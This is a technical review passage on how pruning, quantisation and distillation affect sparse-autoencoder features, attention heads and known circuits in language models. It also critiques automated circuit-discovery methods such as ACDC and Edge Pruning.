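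Removing a feature that almost never fires should have almost no average effect. One would expect a value near 0.7 for both groups if nearly all of the measured change came from reconstruction error. The differences between dense and pruned models also fit this explanation. After 30% pruning with Wanda, the SAEs reconstructed activations slightly better in both Gemma models, and the measured effect fell. In Llama, reconstruction got slightly worse and the effect rose. Borobia and colleagues interpret the fall in the Gemma models as a sign that pruning spread information over more features, but better reconstruction may partly explain it.

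Subtracting only the feature from the activation, replacing **x** with **x** − f**d**, would fix this. Alternatively, comparing the ablated output with the output under full reconstruction would cancel much of the error. Either test should use inputs on which the feature fires. Until someone runs one, the importance of the surviving and lost features is unknown, and the near-equal values don't show that it is equal.

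### One dictionary for both models

Using the same SAE for the dense and the compressed model avoids the problem of matching features. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through both versions, read their activations with one fixed SAE, and correlated each feature's strengths before and after compression. A feature counted as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9.

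The experiments mainly test quantisation, which rounds the weights. In Gemma 2 2B, 99.1% of the features survived rounding to 8 bits, 51.3% survived 6 bits and 12.4% survived 4 bits. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were blurred rather than lost, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. For comparison, Duan also pruned the model by magnitude until its perplexity was close to the 6-bit version's. This took only about 16% sparsity, and 38.6% of the features survived.

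Duan also found that frequent features were more vulnerable, under both quantisation and pruning. Since each comparison used only one dictionary, a shared seed can't explain this, so the result gives some independent support to the pattern Borobia and colleagues reported. It doesn't cover the rarest features, however, because Duan left out every feature that fired on fewer than 0.1% of tokens. This excluded more than half of the dictionary for Gemma 2 and more than four fifths of the one for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Many of the rarest fifth of features in Borobia and colleagues' dictionary, where the average feature fires on 0.7% of tokens, might also have been excluded.

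A feature's peak strength in the dense model, rather than its firing rate, was the best single predictor of survival. Only 5% of Gemma features in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest.

Simple statistics explain why strong features do better. Suppose compression adds a random error of variance v to a feature whose strength has variance V, and the error is unrelated to the feature. The correlation between the old and new strengths is then

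correlation = √(V / (V + v))

The correlation exceeds 0.9 only when V is more than about 4.3 times v. Features with strong signals easily meet this threshold and those with weak signals don't, regardless of how much they contribute to the model's predictions.

The overlap between the features that failed under quantisation and those that failed under pruning supports this explanation. Duan measured it by dividing the number of features that failed under both by the number that failed under at least one. The result for Gemma 2 was 0.79, whereas independent failures would have given about 0.37. Because 48.7% of features failed under quantisation and 61.4% under pruning, 0.79 is the highest value possible, so virtually every feature that failed under quantisation also failed under pruning. For Pythia-70M, the overlap implies that about 94% of the features that failed under quantisation also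 failed under pruning.

Rounding doesn't choose between weights, so if pruning kept the features that a model depends on, there would be little reason for rounding to keep the same ones. Both kinds of compression disturb the activations, and the features with the strongest signals survive. This is close to the rival reading of pruning, in which survival measures robustness. Features with strong signals may also be important, but Duan did not test whether removing them changes the model's output.

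Feature survival also depends on the layer. In Pythia-70M with 6-bit weights, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2 and 62.4% at layer 4. Both figures come from the same compressed model, which has a single perplexity score. Errors from earlier layers build up through a network, which may be why fewer features survived at the later layer.

Perplexity did not reflect the damage. Rounding Gemma 2 to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.6%, even though 18.7% of its features fell below the threshold. Duan's measurements may also explain why Borobia and colleagues found such a high perplexity for the dense version of this model. Its perplexity was 459 on text split into separate blocks of 256 tokens, but 46 with up to 2,048 tokens of context. Comparing the perplexity of pruned versions can still be informative if the context is the same.

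### Good reconstruction and weaker interventions

Another test of a fixed SAE is how well it reconstructs the pruned model's activations. By this measure, features seem to survive pruning very well. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda. SAEs trained on the dense models worked nearly as well on the pruned ones as SAEs trained on the pruned models themselves.

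An SAE can reconstruct a pruned model's activations well even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues tested a published SAE for Gemma 3 on the version from which Wanda had removed half the weights. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the dense model, even though the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020. A few directions with very large variance could dominate this score, so the SAE could score well by reconstructing those directions while the model lost much of what it needs to predict text.

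Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain which changes a reconstruction score is sensitive to. Pruning changes a layer's weight matrix W by some amount ΔW, so on an input x the layer's output moves by ΔW·x. They call the average squared size of this movement the perturbation energy:

ε² = λ₁‖ΔW·v₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔW·v₂‖² + … + λₚ‖ΔW·vₚ‖²

The v's are perpendicular directions in the space of the layer's inputs, and each λ is the average squared strength of the input along that direction. A smaller ε² gives a lower provable upper bound on the SAE's reconstruction error. Magnitude pruning doesn't use the λs, and Wanda approximates them. SparseGPT, another pruning rule for language models, also uses the correlations between inputs.

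The formula also implies something about rare features that the paper does not discuss. Suppose two features are equally strong when active and each is the only feature along one of the v's, but one is active on a tenth of inputs and the other on one input in 10,000. The common feature's λ is 1,000 times larger, so an error of a given size along its direction raises ε² 1,000 times as much. A rule that keeps ε² low should therefore protect common features over rare ones. This agrees with what Hooker and colleagues saw in image classifiers and is the opposite of what Borobia and colleagues propose. Real features overlap, so damage to one often affects others, which makes the preference for common features less clear-cut.

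Gupte, Zhang and Khalili removed half the weights of four language models and kept the SAEs fixed. They measured reconstruction and whether interventions on features still worked. In one test, they trained a classifier on the model's activations so that it learned a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. They then zeroed the SAE features behind the association and scored how much less the classifier relied on it. In the other test, they zeroed the features for one concept and scored whether classifiers for that concept got worse while classifiers for other concepts did not. The table gives averages for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. Higher is better in every column.

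| Model | Predictions preserved under SAE reconstruction | Removing a misleading association | Disrupting only the chosen concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning hardly changed the reconstruction score but reduced the two intervention scores by 57% and 79%. Wanda did not lower the reconstruction score, yet it reduced the intervention scores by 21% and 28%. The pattern varies between models. In Mistral 7B, magnitude pruning had no effect on the score for removing associations but more than halved the other intervention score.

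Gupte, Zhang and Khalili describe a failure in which a feature still fires on the right inputs but no longer influences the model's behaviour. Their scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the classifiers are separate from the model. Zeroing a feature shows whether a classifier can still find a concept in the activations along that direction, but not whether the model's later layers use that direction. The scores are also averages over the chosen features, with no breakdown by firing rate, so they don't show whether rare features degrade more.

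### How a direction can outlast its use

After pruning, a rare feature can keep its direction even though the network fails on the inputs that the feature is for. Suppose an image classifier has to tell a fiddler crab from a rock crab. General crab features add 5 points to both labels, and "rock crab" gets another 0.6 because it was more common in training. Male fiddler crabs have one oversized claw. A feature for this claw has a strength of 2 and an output weight of 0.5, so it adds 1 point to "fiddler crab", which wins by 6.0 to 5.6.

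Suppose pruning halves the strength of the claw feature on every image. The fiddler crab then gets only 5.5 points, which is no longer the highest score, so the network gets the image wrong. Yet the feature is perfectly preserved by the measures of both Borobia and colleagues and Duan. Its direction has not changed, so its cosine similarity with the original is still 1. The correlation between its old and new strengths is also 1, because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. The same happens if the feature keeps its full strength and pruning halves the output weight instead.

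Common images are less vulnerable to this because several features usually support the right answer and the margin is wider. The failure is also hard to see in average accuracy. If such crabs make up one image in 1,000, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Hooker and colleagues' participants saw fine distinctions of this kind far more often in PIEs than in other images.

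The two findings can therefore both be true, and they also concern different kinds of rarity. An atypical photograph may show an unusual combination of common features, while a rare SAE feature may fire on an ordinary word that seldom comes up. Nobody has yet tested both findings in one network. A test could find the inputs on which pruning changes the model's answers, then check what happened to the features active on those inputs.

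A feature's importance can mean its average effect over all tokens or its effect on the tokens where it is active. Suppose one feature changes the output by 1 unit on one token in 10,000, and another changes it by 0.001 units on every token. The second feature's average effect is ten times larger, but on the tokens where the first is active, the first's effect is 1,000 times larger. Most pruning rules use averages over a sample of data, so at best their choices reflect average effect.

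For that reason, whether a feature survives pruning is weak evidence of whether the dense network needed it. Before treating survival as a sign of importance, a researcher would have to remove the feature from the dense network on inputs where it fires, without adding reconstruction error, and measure the effect. Repeating the measurement in the pruned network would show whether the feature still has the same effect there.

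## What happens to attention heads and known circuits in compressed language models

Attention heads are easier to follow through compression than SAE features. A head has a fixed place in the network, so researchers can find it again without training a dictionary, and its attention weights show which words it draws on. For a few behaviours, researchers also know which heads do what, so they can test the premise that surviving structure works as it did before compression.

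### The last heads to go in a translation model

The best early evidence for the "core" reading comes from machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and found heads with three kinds of role. Positional heads attend to the word immediately before or after. Syntactic heads link grammatically related words. In one English-Russian model, the best head at linking a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for a baseline that always picked the most common distance between the two. The third role belonged to a head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

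To see which heads translation needs, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate. They then continued training the finished model to minimise

translation error + λ × expected number of open gates

Raising λ closes more gates, and nearly every gate ended up fully open or closed. BLEU scores translation quality out of 100 by measuring overlap with human translations. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU points of its original score with only 10 heads. On film subtitles, it lost 0.25 points with only 4 heads. When 17 heads remained, they still covered every role, and the positional and syntactic heads were pruned last.

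Covering every role with 17 heads is modest evidence by itself, because several heads shared some of the roles and a random choice might have covered those too. The order in which heads disappeared is stronger evidence. So is a ranking that Voita and colleagues made before pruning, by tracing each prediction back through the dense model and dividing the credit among its heads. Positional heads came out near the top. (A review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, lists them among the least important heads in this study, which is the reverse of what Voita and colleagues report.)

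The main weakness is that the encoder kept learning while its heads were being pruned. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, the part that writes the translation, so that it could not take over the functions of pruned heads, but other heads in the encoder still could. They also identified the surviving heads' roles in the pruned models, so a head may have acquired its role during pruning. In preliminary tests, models trained from scratch with the same number of heads scored only 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than the pruned models, so inheriting heads from the full model gave a small advantage.

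### How many heads can go without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained models without retraining them. One model translated English into French, and the other was BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate logically. Only 8 of the translation encoder's 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to the score when removed individually, and removing 4 of those improved it. The researchers could also reduce most layers to a single head. But in the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder's output, keeping only the best head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by more than 13 points.

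Removing several heads together may hurt a model even if removing any one of them doesn't, as with the four A units in the earlier example. Michel and colleagues next ranked heads across the whole model by a first-order score similar to SNIP's and removed them in that order. Performance held until they had removed 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's, then dropped sharply.

Michel and colleagues' model, which was not retrained after pruning, scored around 30 with about a fifth of the self-attention heads left in either the encoder or the decoder, a loss of about 6 points. Voita and colleagues retrained their model and lost 0.15 points with a similar share of encoder heads. The models and languages differ, but so large a gap suggests that retraining let the remaining heads take over work the removed heads had done.

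Michel and colleagues also found that the split between important and unimportant heads develops during training. After one or two passes through the data, a smaller translation model's score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives one example of such redundancy in a toy model. With two modified attention functions, greedy pruning could reduce the heads to about one for each hidden feature in the data without much loss, so the number of surviving heads was a fair estimate of the number of features the task required.

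*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) more directly challenged the idea that parts which survive compression must be important. In BERT, subnetworks made of the parts judged *worst* also performed well after retraining. The best-scoring parts may still have mattered more before retraining. But if both kinds of subnetwork can learn the task, good performance after retraining is weak evidence that the dense model relied on the retained parts. A stronger test would look at what the parts do before retraining, in a network whose mechanism is already known.

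### A task with a known circuit

For such tests, researchers often use indirect object identification (IOI), the task in Li and Janson's ablation experiment. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Their tests supported this explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

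*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), both by Faumi and Sumanathilaka, use the circuit to examine compressed models. The table follows their classification of heads. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The last column shows how much each class directly adds to the score of "Mary" relative to that of "John" in the intact model.

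| Head type | Number | Role | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 3 | Pass on information about the preceding token | −0.05 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | Detect that a name has appeared before | −0.04 |
| Induction | 5 | Also detect the repeated name, by another route | −0.09 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer later heads away from the subject | +0.38 |
| Name mover | 5 | Attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output | +3.58 |
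| Negative name mover | 2 | Hold back the name being copied | −2.09 |
| Backup name mover | 5 | Copy the name if the name movers fail | +0.43 |

The first three types contribute almost nothing directly because they work through later heads. They find that "John" occurs twice, the S-inhibition heads pass this on, and the name movers then attend to "Mary". (Other sets of heads may also account for the behaviour.)

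Across Faumi and Sumanathilaka's 300 sentences, GPT-2 scores the correct name an average of 2.94 logits above the subject's name, and it scores the correct name higher in 94.8% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model in its own run, so accuracies are best compared within a single study.

### Deleting the circuit and reversing it

In the pruning study, Faumi and Sumanathilaka made twelve versions of GPT-2 by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either its attention heads or its MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random. They did not retrain the models. The table gives accuracy on the IOI sentences, where guessing between the two names would score 50%, and perplexity on short, simple stories, where the intact model scores 11.5.

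| Parts removed | Accuracy at 30%, 50%, 70% | Perplexity at 30%, 50%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 51.4%, 45.7%, 47.9% | 23, 41, 84 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4%, 31.0%, 41.6% | 140, 141, 538 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 17.7%, 33.7%, 42.2% | 75, 262, 18,934 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6%, 38.2%, 47.9% | 102, 300, 1,126 |

Removing the lowest-scoring heads gave the best perplexity at every sparsity, but at 50% it deleted the circuit's output stage. The name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers contributed exactly zero, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka call "zeroing". Someone who took the surviving heads as the core of GPT-2 would have missed the heads that supply the answer on this task. Perplexity barely reflected this loss because ordinary text seldom depends on telling two names apart in this way.

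The pruning score helps explain the choice. It measured the size of a head's query weights, which help determine which tokens the head attends to, but did not measure what the head adds to the output. It also had magnitude pruning's usual problem of scale, because smaller key weights can offset larger query weights.

Even the heads that remained had lost much of their effect. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of heads, 16 of the 26 circuit heads remained, including the two strongest name movers. Those two had supplied 3.16 of the name movers' 3.58 logits in the intact model, but in the pruned model the whole class supplied only about 0.33. The stronger of the two still attended mostly to the correct name, so its presence and attention pattern made the circuit look more intact than its output did.

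Pruning 30% of neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, because neurons belong to the MLP blocks, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below chance. The name movers' contribution went from +3.58 to −1.10, which means they promoted the wrong name. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the subject and 5% to the indirect object. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this "inversion" and attribute it to the loss of information that the heads normally get from the MLP blocks.

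The negative name movers also changed sign, from −2.09 to about +0.48. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count this as further damage, but these heads may still have been working. If they suppress whichever name the name movers promote, they should suppress "John" once the name movers start copying "John".

Heavier neuron pruning brought accuracy back towards 50%, because it weakened the wrong answer as well as the right one. A model with 70% of its neurons missing therefore looked better on this test than one with 30% missing. Perplexity was also misleading, because it was much lower for the inverted model (75) than for the model that had lost 30% of its heads at random (140), although the inverted model was much worse at IOI.

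### Why the neurons mattered

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation of the inversion is uncertain because their paper describes the pruning rule in two incompatible ways. In the discussion of results, they attribute the damage to the loss of the *largest* neurons, which supposedly encode names and positions. But according to the method section, the rule removes the neurons with the *lowest* scores, in which case their explanation can't be right.

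The distribution of cuts across layers may have mattered more than the size of individual neurons' weights. Magnitude pruning ranked all neurons in the model together, so it could have removed most of a layer whose neurons generally have small weights. Random pruning took the same share from every layer. Measurements with an SAE trained on the original model give this explanation some support. After 30% magnitude pruning, the SAE's reconstruction error at layer 1 was more than 350 times its normal value, while randomly pruning as many neurons raised it by only about half. Shuffling the choice of neurons within each layer, as Frankle and colleagues did with masks, would test the explanation. The same control would help interpret the attention head results, since random pruning spread those cuts evenly across layers too.

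Weakened S-inhibition heads may explain more simply why so many damaged models chose the subject. The heads' direct contribution in the inverted model was only 21% of its normal value, and their influence on the name movers weakened in all twelve pruned models. Without that influence, name movers may attend to the name that occurs twice. Eleven of the twelve models preferred the subject on average, so the preference wasn't peculiar to magnitude pruning of neurons. One could test this explanation by restoring the S-inhibition heads' normal output in the inverted model and checking whether the name movers returned to "Mary".

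Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the tests on a second known circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32, a task that relies mostly on its MLP blocks. Removing 30% of neurons by magnitude reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of heads by magnitude reduced it to 66.1%. They conclude that the kind of part removed matters more than the sparsity. But GPT-2's MLP blocks contain about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so removing 30% of neurons also removes more weights than removing 30% of heads. The experiments do show that the damage from a single pruning mask varies greatly between behaviours.

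These results come from one small model and one random seed, so each random-pruning figure rests on a single draw. Even the most mildly pruned model had twice the original perplexity, whereas the argument about core features concerns networks that still perform well. The pruned models were not retrained, so the study can't show whether retraining would make the name movers attend to the right name again, shift their function to other heads, or leave the error in place.

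### Which circuits survive a loss of depth

Distillation involves further training. DistilGPT-2, a distilled version of GPT-2, has 6 layers instead of 12 and started with weights copied from every other layer of the original. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that distillation affected the two known behaviours very differently.

On IOI, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, which is significantly worse than guessing on 1,000 prompts. No component contributed meaningfully to the right answer, and no head took over the name movers' preference for the indirect object. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the model may favour the name it has seen more often, but they did not test this.

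DistilGPT-2 could still do the year comparison, with an accuracy of 87.3% against GPT-2's 94.0%. Its total probability on valid years was 87.7% of GPT-2's. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 is important for this task. In DistilGPT-2, head 1 of layer 4 has nearly the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this active remapping, meaning that distillation moved the mechanism to a shallower layer. They propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the available depth and otherwise collapses.

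The head may have been in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 since before distillation began. Copying every other layer of GPT-2 could easily have made GPT-2's layer 9 the starting point for that layer, and the two heads have the same number within their layers. If so, DistilGPT-2 inherited the head and kept it. It would also have inherited two of GPT-2's strongest name movers, which are in layer 9 too, so their absence could not explain the collapse of IOI. The name movers might have failed because the heads that guide them were gone, or because training changed their function. Checking DistilGPT-2's initial weights would show which heads it started with.

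The proposal about depth is based on only two circuits and one pair of models. The evidence that the year circuit survived is also incomplete. Two early heads that encode the starting year still have a strong causal effect in DistilGPT-2, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not trace the path from those heads through the comparison head to the output.

### Damage that the output hides

An inverted circuit produces wrong answers, but a head can lose much of its function with little change in the answer because other components compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this in the Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. They identified the heads that retrieve the correct name on IOI prompts, damaged them, and compared the drop in the heads' direct contribution with the drop in the model's preference for the correct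 name.

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rounding the weights of ten such heads to 4 bits reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately crude, so this isn't an estimate of the harm from ordinary quantisation. With a better rounding method, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the same model, compared with 91% in the largest, 12-billion-parameter model. In OPT, another model family, the share rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest. The increase was uneven at intermediate sizes, and two of the Pythia models never reached the level of damage that the comparison was meant to match.

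Pruning gave a less consistent result. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the heads using either ordinary random masks or "unlucky" ones. They chose the unlucky masks from up to 200,000 random masks because these removed the most important retrieval heads. The rest of the network compensated less in larger models when the masks were unlucky, but compensation showed no steady trend with model size when they were ordinary. In all these tests, they protected the heads that suppress the copied name, which contribute to the compensation. Ordinary compression would damage some of those heads too.

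In a small model, a pruning rule based only on the output could remove a head that the dense model was using, and the unchanged answer would make the head seem unnecessary. A similar cut might noticeably worsen a larger model's output. Results from GPT-2 small are therefore an uncertain guide to large models, even if their circuits are similar.

### The same components with different features

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether components and features survive compression together. In two models, BLIP-VQA and LLaVA, they compressed the parts that process images and pass the results to the language model, using either Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity or 4-bit quantisation.

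To rank components, the researchers gave the model an altered image, such as one with an object's colour changed. They then restored each component's activity from the original image and measured how far the model's output moved back toward its original answer. To compare features, they trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for two models but gives each entry a separate direction in each model. An entry counts as shared if it is about equally strong in both.

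| Model and compression | Overlap of 25 top components | Correlation of their ranks | Shared features | Average cosine similarity of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA, 4-bit | 0.76 | 0.51 | 64% | 0.69 |
| BLIP-VQA, Wanda | 0.72 | 0.69 | 98% | 0.10 |
| LLaVA, 4-bit | 0.80 | 0.47 | 76% | 0.73 |
| LLaVA, Wanda | 0.76 | 0.76 | 92% | 0.47 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves circuits better than quantisation but rotates or weakens the features inside them. Whether pruning preserves circuits better depends on the measure. Quantisation preserved slightly more of the top 25 components, while Wanda, a pruning method, better preserved their order and the identity of the 25 least important ones.

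The second half would be a striking example of parts that survive compression but change function. But with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, it's unclear in what sense BLIP-VQA's features are still shared. Dictionary entries that never fire may partly explain the low similarity. They made up about 75% of one BLIP-VQA crosscoder trained with Wanda, compared with 24% of the corresponding one for quantisation. If the counts include these entries, many could appear equally strong in both models but point in unrelated directions because training had barely changed them. Repeating the comparison with only active entries would test this.

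Elluru and colleagues also tested behaviour without relying on crosscoders. They gave a larger LLaVA model 420 harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. The original model genuinely refused 39.0% of the requests. After Wanda pruning removed half the weights, it genuinely refused 22.0%, and another 22.0% of its replies were incoherent. Compliance fell slightly, from 61.0% to 56.1%, so counting only harmful answers would have made the pruned model look safer. With 4-bit quantisation, the model refused 33.9% of the requests and was rarely incoherent.

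They also pruned only the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal. Genuine refusals fell to 32.5%, nearly the same as the 32.6% average when they pruned 30 components at random. Pruning only the part that connects vision to language, which had ranked first, left refusals at 35.8%. Evidently, restoring a component's activity can have a large effect even if the component still works after losing half its weights, perhaps because Wanda removes the weights that matter least to that component's output.

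### What counts as a head's job

Whether a surviving head keeps its function depends partly on how one describes that function. The name mover that gave 65% of its attention to the subject had exactly the same weights as before. It still copied the name it attended to, but this meant it supplied the subject instead of the indirect object. Describing its function as supplying the indirect object is the useful choice for explaining how GPT-2 answers correctly, and whether the head does this depends on what it receives from earlier layers as well as on the head itself.

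Knowing which heads survive is therefore not enough to establish that a circuit still works. Attention patterns are useful evidence, but they are not enough either. In GPT-2 with 30% of its heads removed, the strongest name mover head's attention still favoured the right name, even though the name mover heads together contributed less than a tenth of their normal amount. A better check is to run the compressed model on the task, measure the size and direction of each head's contribution, and then intervene on each head to see whether the answer depends on it.

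## Whether pruning for one behaviour finds a single mechanism

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through many rounds of intervention. Newer methods automate the search by, in effect, pruning the network for one behaviour. Ordinary pruning removes weights or units while keeping average performance high, whereas circuit discovery usually leaves the weights alone and removes connections between components, keeping performance high on one kind of prompt. Because circuit discovery involves no retraining, the surviving parts can't learn new functions. But treating the result as the single mechanism still requires assuming that the network uses what survives and that another search would find the same thing.

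### Three ways to prune a model to a circuit

These methods treat a transformer as a graph. Each attention head and MLP block is a node, and an edge connects a component to any later one that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a greedy method called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, testing the edges into each node one at a time. A cut becomes permanent if it barely changes the output:

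D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, circuit) < τ

D is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. With a higher threshold τ, ACDC can cut more edges. On the task of completing a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two existing methods that they adapted to find circuits. One was Michel and colleagues' score for pruning heads.

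ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every cut at once, from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. It scores an edge by

score = (a′ − a) · g

where a is the edge's normal signal, a′ is the signal that would replace it, and g is the slope of the performance measure with respect to the signal. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest effects. Like SNIP's score, this is a first-order estimate that treats each edge separately. A variant that Li and Subramani used averages the slope over several points between a and a′.

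Scoring edges separately can miss those that only work together. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared ACDC with the averaged variant of attribution patching on a copying task. In the four largest of their five models, ACDC's circuits reached 88% to 96% accuracy, while attribution patching circuits of the same size reached 2% to 15%. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to ranking edges independently, which leaves edges that don't connect into a working path.

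Edge Pruning learns a mask by gradient descent. It gives each edge an adjustable number α and uses it to draw a mask value z:

s = sigmoid(log α + (1/β) · log(u / (1 − u)))

z = s · (r − l) + l, cut off at 0 and 1

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the randomness matters. The limits l and r lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, so z is often exactly 0 or 1. The search adjusts the α's to reduce a loss of the form

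loss = fidelity loss + λ · sparsity loss

The fidelity loss is the KL divergence from the full model. The sparsity loss pushes the circuit towards a chosen size, and λ changes during the search to enforce that size.

The doubt about supermasks also applies to these learned masks. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) acknowledges that a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the full model computes them.

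### Replacing a signal or zeroing it

All three methods usually "remove" an edge by replacing its signal with the one it would carry on an altered prompt. For IOI, the altered prompt might have a third name in place of the second "John". A removed edge still carries whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that someone is giving something to someone, so the circuit only has to supply the information that differs.

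Zeroing a removed edge is a stricter test than replacing its signal, because the edge then carries nothing and the remaining edges have to do the task alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on IOI with both methods at the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges with replaced signals and 2,195 with zeros.

Conmy and colleagues prefer replacing signals to setting them to zero, because zeros can push a model into states it would never normally reach, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. But on two small transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC performed poorly with replaced signals and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Researchers can therefore find different circuits for the same task because they define removal differently.

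### Two circuits that share few edges

Chen and colleagues kept the definition fixed and searched for alternatives on purpose. They used DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that zeroes removed edges, and call the resulting standalone circuits "sheaves". Its loss includes a completeness term, which favours circuits whose removal stops the rest of the network from doing the task. After finding one circuit, they added a penalty for reusing its edges:

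loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

Two circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both preferred the correct name on every IOI prompt. Without either circuit's edges, the rest of the network scored about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap between pairs of circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

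Across 20 searches for IOI circuits with the overlap penalty, average accuracy was 99.6%. Together, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random seeds, 20 edges out of 6,560 appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique mechanism in the model and no indispensable core. They also argue that the alternative mechanisms are active during normal operation, unlike backup components that take over only after damage.

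The results clearly show that one search can't identify a unique set of sufficient edges. They are weaker evidence that the model contains independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the second circuit worked independently, the network should still do the task, but it fails. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with what remains of the second circuit. Each circuit passed its test with everything else zeroed, so the test doesn't show how much that circuit contributes when the whole model is running.

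Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting alternative circuits. There are so many ways to choose a set of edges that, if only a limited number of outputs are distinguishable, two different sets must produce nearly the same output. This shows only that the two circuits nearly agree with each other. They assume, rather than prove, that both circuits also stay close to the full model.

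### Testing for a core

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. If two circuits of these sizes were independent random selections from 32,500 edges, they would share

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges

which is an overlap of about 1.9%. The real circuits share twice as many, even though the search penalised the second for reusing the first one's edges. Without the penalty, two circuits of 897 and 971 edges shared 292, for an overlap of 18.5%. Chance would give about 27 shared edges.

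The 20 searches depart even further from chance. Each penalised circuit kept about 2.9% of the edges, so the expected number in all 20 would be

32,500 × 0.029²⁰

which is effectively zero, compared with the 11 that Chen and colleagues found. Random selections would also have covered about 14,000 different edges in total, roughly twice as many as the searches did. The searches evidently kept returning to the same part of the network.

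Uniform chance is a crude baseline because a working circuit needs a path from input to output, and some edges may be useful for almost any task. Checking how many of the 11 edges appear in circuits for other tasks would help separate general-purpose edges from those specific to IOI.

The 11 shared edges also work by themselves, scoring over 90% on IOI with everything else zeroed. Chen and colleagues then searched these edges for the smallest subset that preserved performance and found three that scored 86.7%. When they removed these three edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the three edges before searching, no search found a circuit with accuracy above 80%.

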